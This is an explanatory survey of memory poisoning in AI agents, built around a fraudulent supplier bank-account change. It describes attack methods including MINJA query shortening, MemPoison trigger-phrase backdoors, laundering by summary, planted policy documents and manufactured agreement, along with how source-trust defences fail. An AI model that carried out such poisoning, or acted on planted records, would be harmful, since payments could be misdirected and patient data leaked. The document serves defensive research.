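# Same-Channel Poisoning of AI Agent Memory

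## How agents store memories and label their sources

An AI agent combines a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, with tools for tasks such as reading email, searching the web and entering a payment. The model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and that text is gone when the session ends. Developers therefore give agents a memory, which is information that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. Each stored item is called a record. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort long-term records into facts about the user or the workplace, accounts of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can load and follow again.

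Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious records in an agent's memory store. In same-channel poisoning, the planted record arrives by the same route as genuine ones, so the system gives it the same trust label.

Suppose a company's accounts assistant has stored 1,000 records from the approved mailbox of one supplier, a packaging firm called Hartwell. The records cover prices, deliveries and payment. Twelve are false. Eleven of these misstate small things such as due dates, and the other gives a new bank account for Hartwell's invoices.

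### From a message to a payment

The bank account details came from a message in March, which said that "we" had changed banks and asked for payment, from next month, into the account ending 4471. Some systems would store that text unchanged. Others use a language model to extract the facts, either as free-standing sentences or as entries in a fixed schema. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) gives "User is vegetarian and dairy-free" as an example of a free-standing sentence. Extraction can involve a lot of rewriting. The prompt printed in *MemCode* (2026) tells the model to skip greetings, replace pronouns with names, turn "last week" into an exact date and merge fragments into one complete fact. Under those rules, the message would become something like "Hartwell's invoices are payable to the account ending 4471 from 1 April 2026."

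For most purposes that is a better record than the message, but it omits the sender's address, the phrasing and anything odd that might have made a clerk pause, unless the system stores them separately. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a summariser acting within its permissions can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They describe an experiment in which stored notes sometimes put a user's claim more confidently than the user had. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a further step in some designs, which estimate a fact's long-term value before storing it and set its priority accordingly. New bank details would presumably score well, and a false account number would score as high as a true one because the estimate measures only usefulness.

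Next the system has to reconcile the new fact with what it already holds, including Hartwell's old account, ending 2085. The widely studied memory layer Mem0 has done this in two ways. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which the system fetched the ten stored records most similar to each new fact and a language model chose one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing record, delete a record that the new fact contradicted, or do nothing. A false account number could therefore lead the model to delete the true one. Version 2.0.0, dated 14 April 2026 in the release notes (Mem0, *SDK & Tools*), removed updating and deleting, so the pipeline now only adds facts. In the migration guide's example (Mem0, *Platform*), a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and the system keeps both cities with their dates.

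So the old account number survives, which helps anyone who later has to work out what happened. But the agent may now retrieve either number when someone pays Hartwell, and Mem0 says that its retrieval ranks current information higher, which will normally favor a fraudulent number because it is newer.

The system stores the record's text alongside its embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, a and b, using the cosine of the angle between them, cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|). This value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common.

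Weeks later a clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice from Hartwell. The system embeds the request, compares it with the stored embeddings and returns the closest records, often a fixed number of them. Karunanidhi, who developed the open-source memory layer Aegis, retrieved fifteen records per question when studying it in *Utility Under Attack* (2026). Mem0 now adds keyword matches and a bonus for shared names to the similarity score. These signals measure what a record is about. The records for 2085 and 4471 are about the same supplier and subject, so both are close to the request, and their closeness doesn't show which is true.

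The retrieved records go into the context alongside the clerk's request, and the model treats them as background knowledge. A poisoned record may therefore lead this agent to make a bank transfer, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chat assistant might.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs this cycle in five existing memory systems, describes it with two equations. Mₜ is the memory after session t, xₜ is the user's request, and τₜ is everything that happened during the session. Before the session, the system retrieves cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ). After the session, it updates the memory to Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). Here ρ and U are whatever search and update procedures the system uses.

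The cycle feeds on itself, because the retrieved text cₜ influences what happens in the session, and what happens in the session goes into memory. Yang and colleagues leave the retrieved text itself out of what they write back, so as to rule out plain copying, and they still show a payload spreading to new records in one of the systems, A-MEM. If the accounts assistant pays 4471 and notes the payment, the store holds two records in favour of that account where it had one. (Mem0's current pipeline stores facts that the agent itself states with the same weight as facts from the user.)

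*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a help-desk example. While looking into a login failure, an agent reads a log entry from an outside address that lists a user, Bob, as a verified administrator. The agent grants Bob administrator rights and then stores a record that he has them. The record is accurate, but Bob has those rights only because of a false log entry. A later session relies on the record to give his requests extra trust.

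### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the better-known attack, someone places instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Yang and colleagues illustrate how memory poisoning differs with an email in which an attacker falsely claims that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory that believes the claim may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left the context. According to Dash and colleagues, injected text has to be in the context every time, while poisoning needs only one successful write to memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists memory and context poisoning among its top risks for agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a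 Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward.

Dash and colleagues list three objectives the attacker must meet: the agent must write something to memory, the content must be what the attacker wants, and a later request must retrieve it and let it influence the agent. The attack fails if any of these is not met. But the write and the harm can be weeks apart, which makes defense harder. Lin and colleagues note that a check confined to one session cannot cover both.

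A poisoned record also need not contain an instruction, and for the Hartwell case this difference matters more than duration. One of Karunanidhi's poisoned records is an ordinary exchange in which the assistant tells a user that they have 15 Spotify playlists, when they have 20. The record about account 4471 also contains no command for a filter to find, but the assistant will still act on it when the next invoice falls due.

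### Channels and source labels

A channel is the route by which content reaches memory. The usual ones are:

- the user's own messages, and settings made by whoever runs the system;
- the output of tools, which includes email and calendar software;
- web pages, documents and log files that the agent reads in the course of a task;
- writes from other agents that use the same store.

Dash and colleagues identify four triggers for writing to memory. The content may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The agent may have a standing policy, often as vague as saving whatever seems important. The system may compact a long session into a summary when the context window fills up or the session closes. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Hartwell's message most likely entered memory through the standing policy or the summary, without anyone asking the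 assistant to remember it.

A source label is the trust level that a system attaches to a record based on the channel it arrived on. Software can assign this label without examining the content. It checks which connection delivered the text and whether the sender passed an identity check, then stores the corresponding trust level with the record. A source-trust defence is any rule that filters, ranks or weights records by these labels.

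Aegis labels each memory when it is written. Karunanidhi gives the labels' numeric values: untrusted is 0.0, unknown 0.5, internal 0.7, privileged 0.85 and system 1.0. A caller may declare a level no higher than that of its principal, the person or service whose identity the system has authenticated, so it can lower the trust of what it writes but not raise it above the principal's level.

*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) is a framework that vets each proposed record before the agent stores it. It scores a record's source on whether the source is inside the organisation, whether it has proved its identity, and whether the channel is sound. An unverified outsider scores 0.0, a verified outsider or an unverified insider 0.5, and a verified insider 1.0. A comparison by channel shows that the two schemes do not fully match.

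| What arrives | Karunanidhi's trust map | Roy and Basu's source score |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a signed-in employee using the agent | internal (0.7) or privileged (0.85) | 1.0 |
| Output of an in-house tool running without user credentials | untrusted (0.0) | 0.5 |
| Signed message from a known vendor, received through a tool | untrusted (0.0) | 0.5 |
| Email from an unknown sender, received through a tool | untrusted (0.0) | 0.0 |

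Hartwell's mailbox falls in the third row, and neither default suits it well. Aegis would treat the supplier's messages like any other tool output. A company that wants its assistant to rely on those messages has good reason to approve the mailbox and have an authorised principal write its records as internal, with a score of 0.7. MemSentry automatically accepts only internal records with scores above 0.5, so every message from Hartwell, honest or not, would go to a human reviewer at best. It is unknown how well that works, because 700 of the 1,000 scenarios in Roy and Basu's test set came from authenticated insiders and the other 300 from unauthenticated outsiders, so neither 0.5 category was tested.

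All 1,000 records get whichever number the company chooses. A source label shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Karunanidhi says explicitly that an untrusted record may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. This also makes labels practical, because nobody has to know whether a claim is true to label it. Roy and Basu face the same limit. Their threat model includes an attacker who has taken over an employee's account. Because the identity check still succeeds, whatever the attacker writes scores 1.0.

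Both schemes also depend on correct source labels, which are hard for many current agents to produce. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in today's systems for tracking where stored entries came from. Once user messages, tool output and old memories share one context, the model cannot reliably tell them apart, and a summary of that mixture has no obvious single source.

### Same-channel poisoning

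Memory can be poisoned even when every source label is correct. In same-channel poisoning, the false record carries the same source label as the genuine records it competes with. The name is descriptive, and researchers have not settled on a term. The shared label does not have to be a high one. If an agent learns shop opening hours only from web pages, all its records on that subject are labeled 0.0, and a false page competes with true ones on equal terms.

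In Karunanidhi's main experiment, the poison came in through a channel already marked as untrusted. For each of 120 questions in a standard memory test, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. These 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the corpus, and with no source weighting, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A small share of poison can therefore badly damage a memory, at least in this one system with this one retriever. But the false records were labelled untrusted and the genuine conversation internal, which left a trust gap of 0.7 that a source-trust defence could use. Hartwell's twelve false records are also 1.2% of its 1,000, but there is no trust gap between them and the other 988.

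Much of the research does not address this situation. Karunanidhi assumes an attacker who cannot raise the trust level of what they write, and Dash and colleagues exclude anyone who can act as the user. These assumptions are sensible ways to keep a study manageable, but an attacker inside Hartwell's mailbox satisfies both. The attacker never touches the company's own accounts and does not need to raise the trust level of their messages, because the company has already approved the mailbox.

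## How false records enter through a trusted channel

An attacker who has taken over Hartwell's mailbox can store a false record under the same source label as the true ones. The label is correct, because the message did arrive from Hartwell's approved address. A stranger without access to the mailbox can sometimes get a false record stored under that label too, if the system loses track of the fact that the text came in through an untrusted channel and mislabels it.

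A source label records only the channel a record came through, so a false record sent from a hijacked mailbox is still labelled correctly. Developers can correct wrong labels by tracking origins better, but better tracking would only confirm this one. Usage varies, however, and Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes the output of a compromised trusted channel as mislabelled.

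### How untrusted text gains a trusted label

Laundering is any change that gives untrusted content a trusted label. Louck considers an attacker who can put text into things the agent reads, such as web pages, documents and other people's messages, but can't forge a label directly, break the cryptography or act as the user. This attacker can still launder a record by getting the agent to summarise it, getting a trusted tool to return it, or planting several records that seem to agree.

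Suppose a stranger writes to the company's general enquiries address, which nobody has approved as a source, and says that Hartwell now takes payment at the account ending 4471. The assistant reads the email while sorting the inbox and, when the session ends, writes a note of what it learned in its own words. A system that labels records by their writer will label this one as the assistant's own work. Louck gives a similar example. An agent reads a web page with instructions on where to send the customer list whenever backups come up. It saves the instructions in a note, and weeks later sends the list because a user has asked about backups.

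A more careful system links each note to its source material. Louck examines one such design, MemLineage, which uses a language model to identify what a record derives from. If the paraphrase is loose enough, the model can't connect the note with the email, and the system treats the note as trusted by default. Developers could reverse that default so that the system refuses to act whenever the origin is unclear. When Louck tried this with three models, the success rate of laundering by summary fell from 78% to zero, but the stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

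When the text came through a trusted tool, the attack worked 74% of the time under either default. A company might reasonably approve its document search as a tool, but the search returns whatever the documents contain, including text in a PDF that an outsider sent in. The record's link to the tool is intact and accurate, but it doesn't show that an outsider wrote the text.

An attacker can make a false claim more credible by planting several records, even if every one keeps its untrusted label. Some systems treat agreement between records as evidence, so two emails from different free addresses that both name account 4471 can give the claim more credibility than either would alone. One person may have sent both emails, in which case the system rated each source correctly but was wrong to treat them as independent.

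Louck gives a general definition of the weakness. Let D(x) be the trust level that a defence D assigns to a record x, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent to trusted, and let τ be any sequence of these laundering steps. The defence is malleable if there is some record and some sequence for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x),

which means that the attacker can raise a record's standing without the consent of anyone trusted. Louck then wrote the cycle of storing, retrieving and acting as a formal model and ran a model checker on it, a program that explores every state the model can reach. For defences that judge a record by its text, or by a link inferred from its text, the checker found a successful attack with only three steps: store an untrusted record, paraphrase it, act on it. The model is tiny, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. That hardly weakens this particular result,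 since a larger memory allows the same three steps.

Louck also ran the attacks on eight models from six vendors, in simulated tasks such as paying an invoice or sending data. With no defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. A defence that scored the content of each record stopped all the direct attacks but left the success rate of laundered attacks at 68%. The version that follows links between records also stopped the direct attacks, and it lowered the success rate of laundered attacks to 47%.

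Louck built these comparison defences to stand for whole classes of product, and the content-scoring rule accepts a claim if any supporting record looks harmless or if two records assert it. A rule like that is bound to accept a harmless-looking paraphrase. So the percentages illustrate the argument well, but they are weak evidence about how often laundering would succeed against a deployed system. (Louck's own defence, which ties a record's authority to its original source, belongs with the other limits on what a remembered claim can authorise.)

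### A planted policy

Many systems do not label their stored records. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built an attack, Semantic Norm Drift, on such a system. In this system, three agents prepare reports for a company's board. One retrieves the relevant policies, another summarises what they require, and the last writes the report. All three share a document store, and their outputs go back into it after each session.

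The attacker uploads a single document, written in the style of a compliance policy, that makes it seem reports should include a customer or patient identifier the real rules forbid. The system saves the document to the agents' shared store without recording who supplied it. In later sessions, the agents' searches return it alongside the company's genuine policies, and the agents follow it. The attacker needs permission to upload a document and some knowledge of the field, but no access to the model or its instructions. According to Ahad and colleagues, three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, treat everything in that store as trusted by default.

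The study tested 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, in a store that also held 90 genuine ones. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agent cited the planted document in its written reasoning as an authority for including the forbidden identifier, then included it. In the other six, it included the identifier without mentioning the document. Some planted documents described procedures in general terms without naming the identifier. In five of ten such cases, the agent worked out which identifier the "policy" called for.

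The 59 of 65 figure describes how agents reasoned when the attack had already worked, so it is not a success rate. A case counted as valid only if two safety classifiers had passed the document, most of the agents' searches had retrieved it, and it had changed what the agents wrote. The reasoning also came from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which had drafted most of the planted documents, and a model may be unusually likely to accept text it wrote.

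The attack also worked on four other small open models that were not used in the drafting. On average, the planted document raised the share of outputs with the forbidden identifier by 51 to 64 percentage points, compared with 69 for gpt-oss-20b. The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the method. In a comparison of two methods, a plain text search found the identifier in 19% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without spelling out its name. That is plausible, but the higher figure still depends on the judge.

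The harm also grew over time. In a longer trial with 14 of the most effective documents, the share of outputs without the identifier fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after twenty. The share did not fall in control runs without a planted document. Each report that followed the false policy went back into the store, where it could serve as a precedent written by the company's own agents. This laundering by summary needs no further effort from the attacker after the upload. Ahad and colleagues propose marking outside uploads as external, but they acknowledge that the mark disappears when an agent absorbs the document into its own summary.

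Whether marking uploads would help depends on who uploaded the document. If it arrived as an email attachment from a stranger, "external" is the correct label and the system should have applied it. But companies also give upload permission to their own compliance staff, and a planted policy uploaded from one of their accounts would correctly get the same label as the real policies.

### A correct label and a hostile writer

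In 2025 Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA, short for memory injection attack. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory, such as an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions from patient records. The attacker never accesses the memory store directly and only asks the agent questions.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can plant false records in a health-records agent's memory by asking it questions. The agent saves past questions with its answers and retrieves similar ones as examples for new questions. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A, then adds a plausible reason for looking up patient B instead, intermediate steps that connect the two, and a signal that the exchange is worth remembering. If the agent goes along with this, it stores an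 example in which a question about A leads to B's data. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the stored example is short and looks routine. A doctor who later asks about A may get B's results.

Every label in this sequence is correct. The attacker signed in as themselves, and the agent wrote the record during its normal work. Roy and Basu's scheme gives a signed-in employee a score of 1.0, so the attacker's questions would score the same as the doctor's.

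Dong and colleagues reported that the agent stored the planted content in over 95% of attempts and the attack achieved its aim in over 70% of attempts on most of their datasets. Sunil and colleagues suspected that these figures were high largely because the memory was nearly empty. They retested the attack with one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, using 50 wordings of the planted instruction. The percentages in the table are attack success rates.

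| Genuine records already stored | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | under 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records, only two of them about patient A, were enough to defeat the attack almost completely. This happened because the agent ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The doctor's question mentions only patient A, while the poisoned records mention both A and B, so genuine records about A alone tend to be closer to the question. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made little difference because the extra poisoned records also mentioned both patients.

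Retrieving more records made the attack work again. But the test used four attack queries and six genuine records, so an agent that retrieved ten records was probably reading its whole memory. The 38% result may reflect the small size of the test more than the effect of retrieving many records in a hospital.

Sunil and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that real health systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison in this way. The two records competed with the poison because they were about the same patient, and a million records about other patients would not have helped. Karunanidhi's false exchanges made up a tiny share of the corpus but did serious damage because three of them directly targeted each question. Hartwell may have sent the company hundreds of delivery notes but stated its bank details only once. The false record would then have only one competitor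 on the question of where to send the money.

Extraction is another obstacle for MINJA. MINJA's design assumes that the agent stores exchanges more or less whole, but many memory systems extract facts and rewrite them. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran MINJA on three such systems, A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, and it succeeded in only 1% to 26% of attempts. The extractors dropped parts of the planted reasoning or split it across several records, so a later search recovered only fragments.

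Wang and colleagues designed the MemPoison attack to survive extraction. It plants a backdoor, a record that stays inactive until a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in a later request. The user can type the trigger, or it can come from a document they ask the agent to read. For the attack to work, the trigger and the harmful content must pass through extraction together and nearly unchanged. So the attacker joins them in one statement that makes sense only as a whole, which makes the extractor more likely to keep it as one fact. The attacker also chooses a trigger that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, since language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text.

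The attacker searches for a trigger phrase on their own computer, using a publicly available embedding model. The search favours phrases that make the embeddings of texts containing them cluster tightly, as measured by their average squared distance from their common centre. It also penalises phrases that place those embeddings too close to the embeddings of ordinary records. The agent should therefore retrieve the planted record when a request contains the trigger, but not otherwise.

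Wang and colleagues filled each memory with 2,000 genuine records and planted one false record in a single turn of conversation. When a request contained the trigger, the agent followed the planted content 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the memory system and the subject. It answered other questions about as well as before. After 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, during which the systems merged, updated or discarded records, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

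The Hartwell fraud needs none of this engineering, because a clerk who asks where to pay Hartwell will retrieve records about Hartwell's bank account with or without a trigger. In a comparison run closer to this case, Wang and colleagues stated the false content in ordinary conversation, without a trigger, and the three systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. It then had no effect on the test requests, presumably because these came from general question sets unrelated to the planted claim. So it was easy to get a plainly stated falsehood into memory. The difficulty was in making it surface in unrelated conversations, which someone who wants to redirect a supplier's payments doesn't need to do.

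Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes, an open-source agent with long-term memory, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time when Hermes ran on Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 or Kimi-k2.5, 71% of the time on GPT-5.4, and 12% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had followed the planted record 88% of the time in an earlier test, in which a separate system stored the memories and Claude only wrote the answers. In Hermes, Claude also selects what to store, and it usually did not store the recommendation. It was therefore far better at keeping a suspicious claim out of memory than at rejecting one already there. It may be less likely to reject a change of bank account than harmful medical advice.

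### Stolen accounts and honest mistakes

A legitimate user of the system can carry out both attacks, and so can an outsider who takes over a user's account. Wang and colleagues note that in a shared workspace, messages from one compromised member account can affect what the agent later tells everybody else. Louck's guarantees depend on every channel being authenticated, for example by signed responses from tools, so that each label is correct when the system writes the record. A message from a stolen mailbox would pass all those checks. Louck accepts this limit, so he requires more than one independent source before an untrusted claim can lead to an action.

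A false record may also come from an honest mistake. A clerk at Hartwell could mistype a digit of the company's account number, and the assistant would store the result under the same label as everything else from the mailbox. The next payment would go astray, and a search for signs of malice would not catch the error. Asking the clerk again would usually produce the right number, but an attacker who controls the mailbox would confirm the wrong one.

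The memory system can also create false records by accident. When Wang and colleagues let a system merge its records over repeated rounds of harmless conversation, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40. The store did contain one planted record, but it was designed to stay out of ordinary answers. They attribute the drop mainly to summaries that ran related details together or added unsupported ones. Such summaries are false but correctly labelled as the agent's own.

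### One label for many authors

The examples so far have had one writer at a time on each channel, but many of the channels a workplace agent learns from have dozens. Everyone in a company may be able to edit the wiki, any customer can open a support ticket, and several staff and an outside bookkeeper may send from a supplier's accounts mailbox. If the system labels records by the connection they arrive through, everyone who writes through a channel gets the same label, and records from the least careful or least honest writer are trusted as much as those from the most reliable.

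Shared memory extends the problem from what the agent reads to what it remembers. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Tag, a single agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up lasting context from what they say. The health-records agent that Sunil and colleagues tested pools questions from doctors, nurses and other staff because one person's query is often useful to another. That is a good reason to share memory, but sharing it also allowed a single user to affect everyone's answers.

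Labelling records by author would help to some extent, because the system could then give a new contractor's wiki edits and chat messages less weight than those of the head of purchasing. But someone who takes over the head of purchasing's account can still add a false record under the same name as the many genuine ones. The company may not be able to label outside messages by author at all, since it can't tell which of Hartwell's employees, if any, wrote a message sent from Hartwell's accounts address.

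### What the benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks follow poisoned content from entry to effect, but neither quite covers a false record with a correct label. MPBench, by Dash and colleagues, has 3,240 test cases. The attacker hides content in something the agent reads, such as an email, file or web page. After each task, a language model judges whether the content has reached memory. A new session then begins with a related request, to test whether the stored content affects the agent.

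Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first of these steps, writing to memory, whereas most other work uses it for the final outcome. By that measure, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time against an agent called OpenClaw and 67% of the time against Hermes. Of the records written to each agent's memory, 17% later influenced OpenClaw and 65% influenced Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

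The most relevant type of attack for Hartwell is a plausible false fact with no instruction attached. OpenClaw stored such facts in 8.3% of cases, and 5.9% of those stored had a later effect, or about one attempt in 200. Hermes stored them in 64.5% of cases, and 42.1% of those stored had a later effect, or a little over one attempt in four. A developer's choice of when the agent writes to memory and when it reads from it can thus change the risk about fiftyfold, at least for this model and these tasks. Manufactured agreement also affected what was stored. When the attacker made the same claim in several places, Hermes gave the claim more importance because it was repeated when summarising, and stored it in 85% of cases.

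In its email, Slack and web tasks, MPBench gives the agent the attacker's text in a block marked as outside data and tells the agent to treat it as untrusted. When the text still reached memory, the agent had turned content correctly labeled as low-trust into a record that it later used as its own knowledge. MPBench therefore gives a fair picture of this laundering. But Dash and colleagues exclude both stores shared by several users and attackers who can write through the user's channel, so the benchmark omits the purest form of same-channel poisoning, in which a hostile writer has a legitimate place in the system, as in MINJA or an attack from a compromised workspace account.

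Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to compare memory systems over longer periods. It has 155 task sequences drawn from office work, travel, banking and Slack, some of them 60 sessions long. In 31 of the sequences, the memory starts with dozens of earlier conversations, so the poison has more to compete with. The attacker's text enters once, at the end of an otherwise genuine tool result. This is closer to the shared mailbox than anything in MPBench, because any label on that result would cover both the genuine content and the attacker's text. However, the text tries to induce a particular behaviour, while the record about Hartwell's account only states a false fact.

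The benchmark distinguishes persistence, in which the original poisoned record keeps turning up, from propagation, in which later sessions write the poison into new records. It also has two measures of harm, both of which count only sessions after the one in which the poison arrived. Behavioral reach is the share of runs in which the attacker's aim is achieved at least once. Task-level behavioral reach is the share of all later sessions, across all runs, in which it is achieved. If ten runs each have 20 later sessions, and the attack works exactly once in each run, behavioral reach is 100% and task-level behavioral reach is 5%. Behavioral reach matters more for a fraudulent payment, since one transfer may be enough. A preference that slightly skews every answer would show up better in the task-level figure.

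Yang and colleagues found that the attack could affect all five memory systems they tested, though to very different degrees. Attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31% when they had a language model revise the attacker's text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. A system that resists a generic attack may therefore do worse against an attacker who has studied it.

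### Cases outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence from real deployments. Dash and colleagues cite incidents that involved Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Ahad and colleagues report that, over 60 days, Microsoft's Defender security team identified 31 companies in 14 industries that were poisoning the memory of AI assistants. This shows that people outside research, including businesses, have tried the technique. Elsewhere, Ahad and colleagues describe the same 31 companies as stuck repeatedly retraining models that are not at fault, which is a different claim that the count does not support. The count also does not give a success rate or show whether the planted records had the same labels as the genuine ones around them.

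## Why a source label cannot separate two records from the same source

The accounts assistant holds 1,000 records from Hartwell's mailbox, 12 of them false. All 1,000 have the label "internal", which scores 0.7. A source-trust defence can use that score to filter records, rank them, or weigh them as evidence for a belief, but it treats two records with the same score the same way. The choice between the accounts ending 2085 and 4471 then depends on something else, such as the wording of each record, its similarity to the request, or how many records name each account. An attacker who writes from the mailbox can influence all of these.

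### Filtering

Bayes' rule gives the amount that a label can reveal about a record. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of falsehood, given the label = odds beforehand × P(label | false) / P(label | true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often false records have the label with how often true ones do. For Hartwell's mailbox, the odds that a record is false are 12 to 988 before considering the label. Every record has the label, whether true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 12 to 988, a 1.2% chance.

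A likelihood ratio above 1 would help, though often less than one might expect. In one of Karunanidhi's test memories, 1.18% of the records were false and all of them were labeled untrusted, but so were harmless records that made up another 18.7% of the total. The likelihood ratio there is about 5.3, so the label raises the chance that a record is false from 1.2% to about 6%. A filter that drops untrusted records therefore discards roughly sixteen harmless ones for each false one.

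When the ratio is 1, a filter cannot make even that trade-off, because it admits all of Hartwell's records at a threshold of 0.7 or lower and rejects them all at any higher threshold. Sending the records to a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem either, because the reviewer can't use the label to decide which to check first. A reviewer who checked 100 at random would have a one in ten chance of seeing the false bank details.

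Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested a filter of this kind. Six agents read fictional sources and proposed claims for a shared memory, and an admission rule decided which claims to accept. A separate model then answered a question using only that memory. One rule accepted a claim if a recent source of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. Across four language models, 6% to 9% of runs produced false answers under this rule, compared with 32% to 47% when the memory accepted every claim.

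When an agent saw a false claim beside a reworded copy labelled as web text, the rule kept the claim out and the model never gave the false answer. But when the same kind of copy was labelled as a register document, the model gave the false answer 70% of the time. In another test, the second source was a separate restatement of the claim, also labelled as a register document. The rule admitted the claim in 95% of the 20 cases where it was false and in 100% of the cases where it was true. With so few false cases, the likelihood ratio of 0.95 is hard to distinguish from 1. The rule's good overall record therefore came from scenarios in which authoritative sources were mostly right.

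Correctly sourced errors can also arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied agents that keep notes of who has authorised what. Its source filter kept a note only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant permission. The filter removed most of the notes that relied on the wrong person, but it changed nothing in the cybersecurity tasks, where no note cited a source it would reject. The wrong notes that passed the filter cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed. In tests on 30 of these cases, agents took an unauthorised action in 58 of 60 runs with the wrong notes and in none of 60 runs with exact notes.

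### Ranking

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision. Aegis, Karunanidhi's memory layer, uses the label more gently, as one part of the score that decides which records reach the model. For a record m and a request q, the score is:

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + w_e · e(m) + w_d · d(m) + w_p · p(m)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the record and the request, τ is the number assigned to the source label, and each w is a weight that the developer sets. The last three terms cover how useful the record has been, how old it is, and other details of its origin. Because the score is a sum, greater similarity to the request can offset a poor source label.

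Suppose that a true and a false record are equal on the last three terms. The true one ranks higher if

w_s · sim_true + w_t · τ_true > w_s · sim_false + w_t · τ_false

which rearranges to

sim_false − sim_true < w_t · (τ_true − τ_false) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the similarity advantage a false record must exceed to overtake the true one. In Karunanidhi's main experiment, the labels of the genuine and false records were 0.7 apart. Aegis shipped with w_t at 0.15 and w_s at 0.60, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tried a w_t of 0.35 with a w_s of 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

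Karunanidhi took the 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. Every exchange became a record, which gave around 250 records per question, and a reader model, Claude Sonnet 5, received the 15 that ranked highest. It had to answer from those records alone or say that they did not contain the answer. A model wrote three false exchanges for each question, reusing the question's key words, in a single pass and with no tuning against the search system. The shared words still gave the 360 false records a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, and Aegis's text screening rejected none of them.

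| Set-up | Margin | Accuracy | Utility retained | Share of retrieved records that were false | Questions where a false record ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poison, labels ignored | 0 | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poison, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poison, higher trust weight | 0.544 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

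The shipped defence did almost nothing because its margin of 0.175 was smaller than the false records' advantage of 0.32. All three false records still reached the reader for every question, filling 20% of the 15 slots, and the small gain in accuracy was well within chance (p = 0.80). With a margin of 0.544, which exceeds the advantage, a false record hardly ever ranked first, but accuracy recovered to only a little over half its normal level. An average of 1.3 false records per question still reached the top 15 because they had to outrank only the fifteenth-best trusted record, not the genuine evidence.

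In all of this, the trust difference was 0.7 in the defender's favour. If the false records had come through the same channel as the true ones, τ_true − τ_false would be zero, and so would the margin at every value of w_t. Suppose the request to pay Hartwell has a similarity of 0.80 with the record for 4471 and 0.78 with the record for 2085, and both records are internal. The similarity and trust terms then add up to 0.585 and 0.573 under the shipped weights, and to 0.605 and 0.596 under the higher trust weight. The false record, for 4471, stays ahead in both cases because the two records gain the same amount from their labels.

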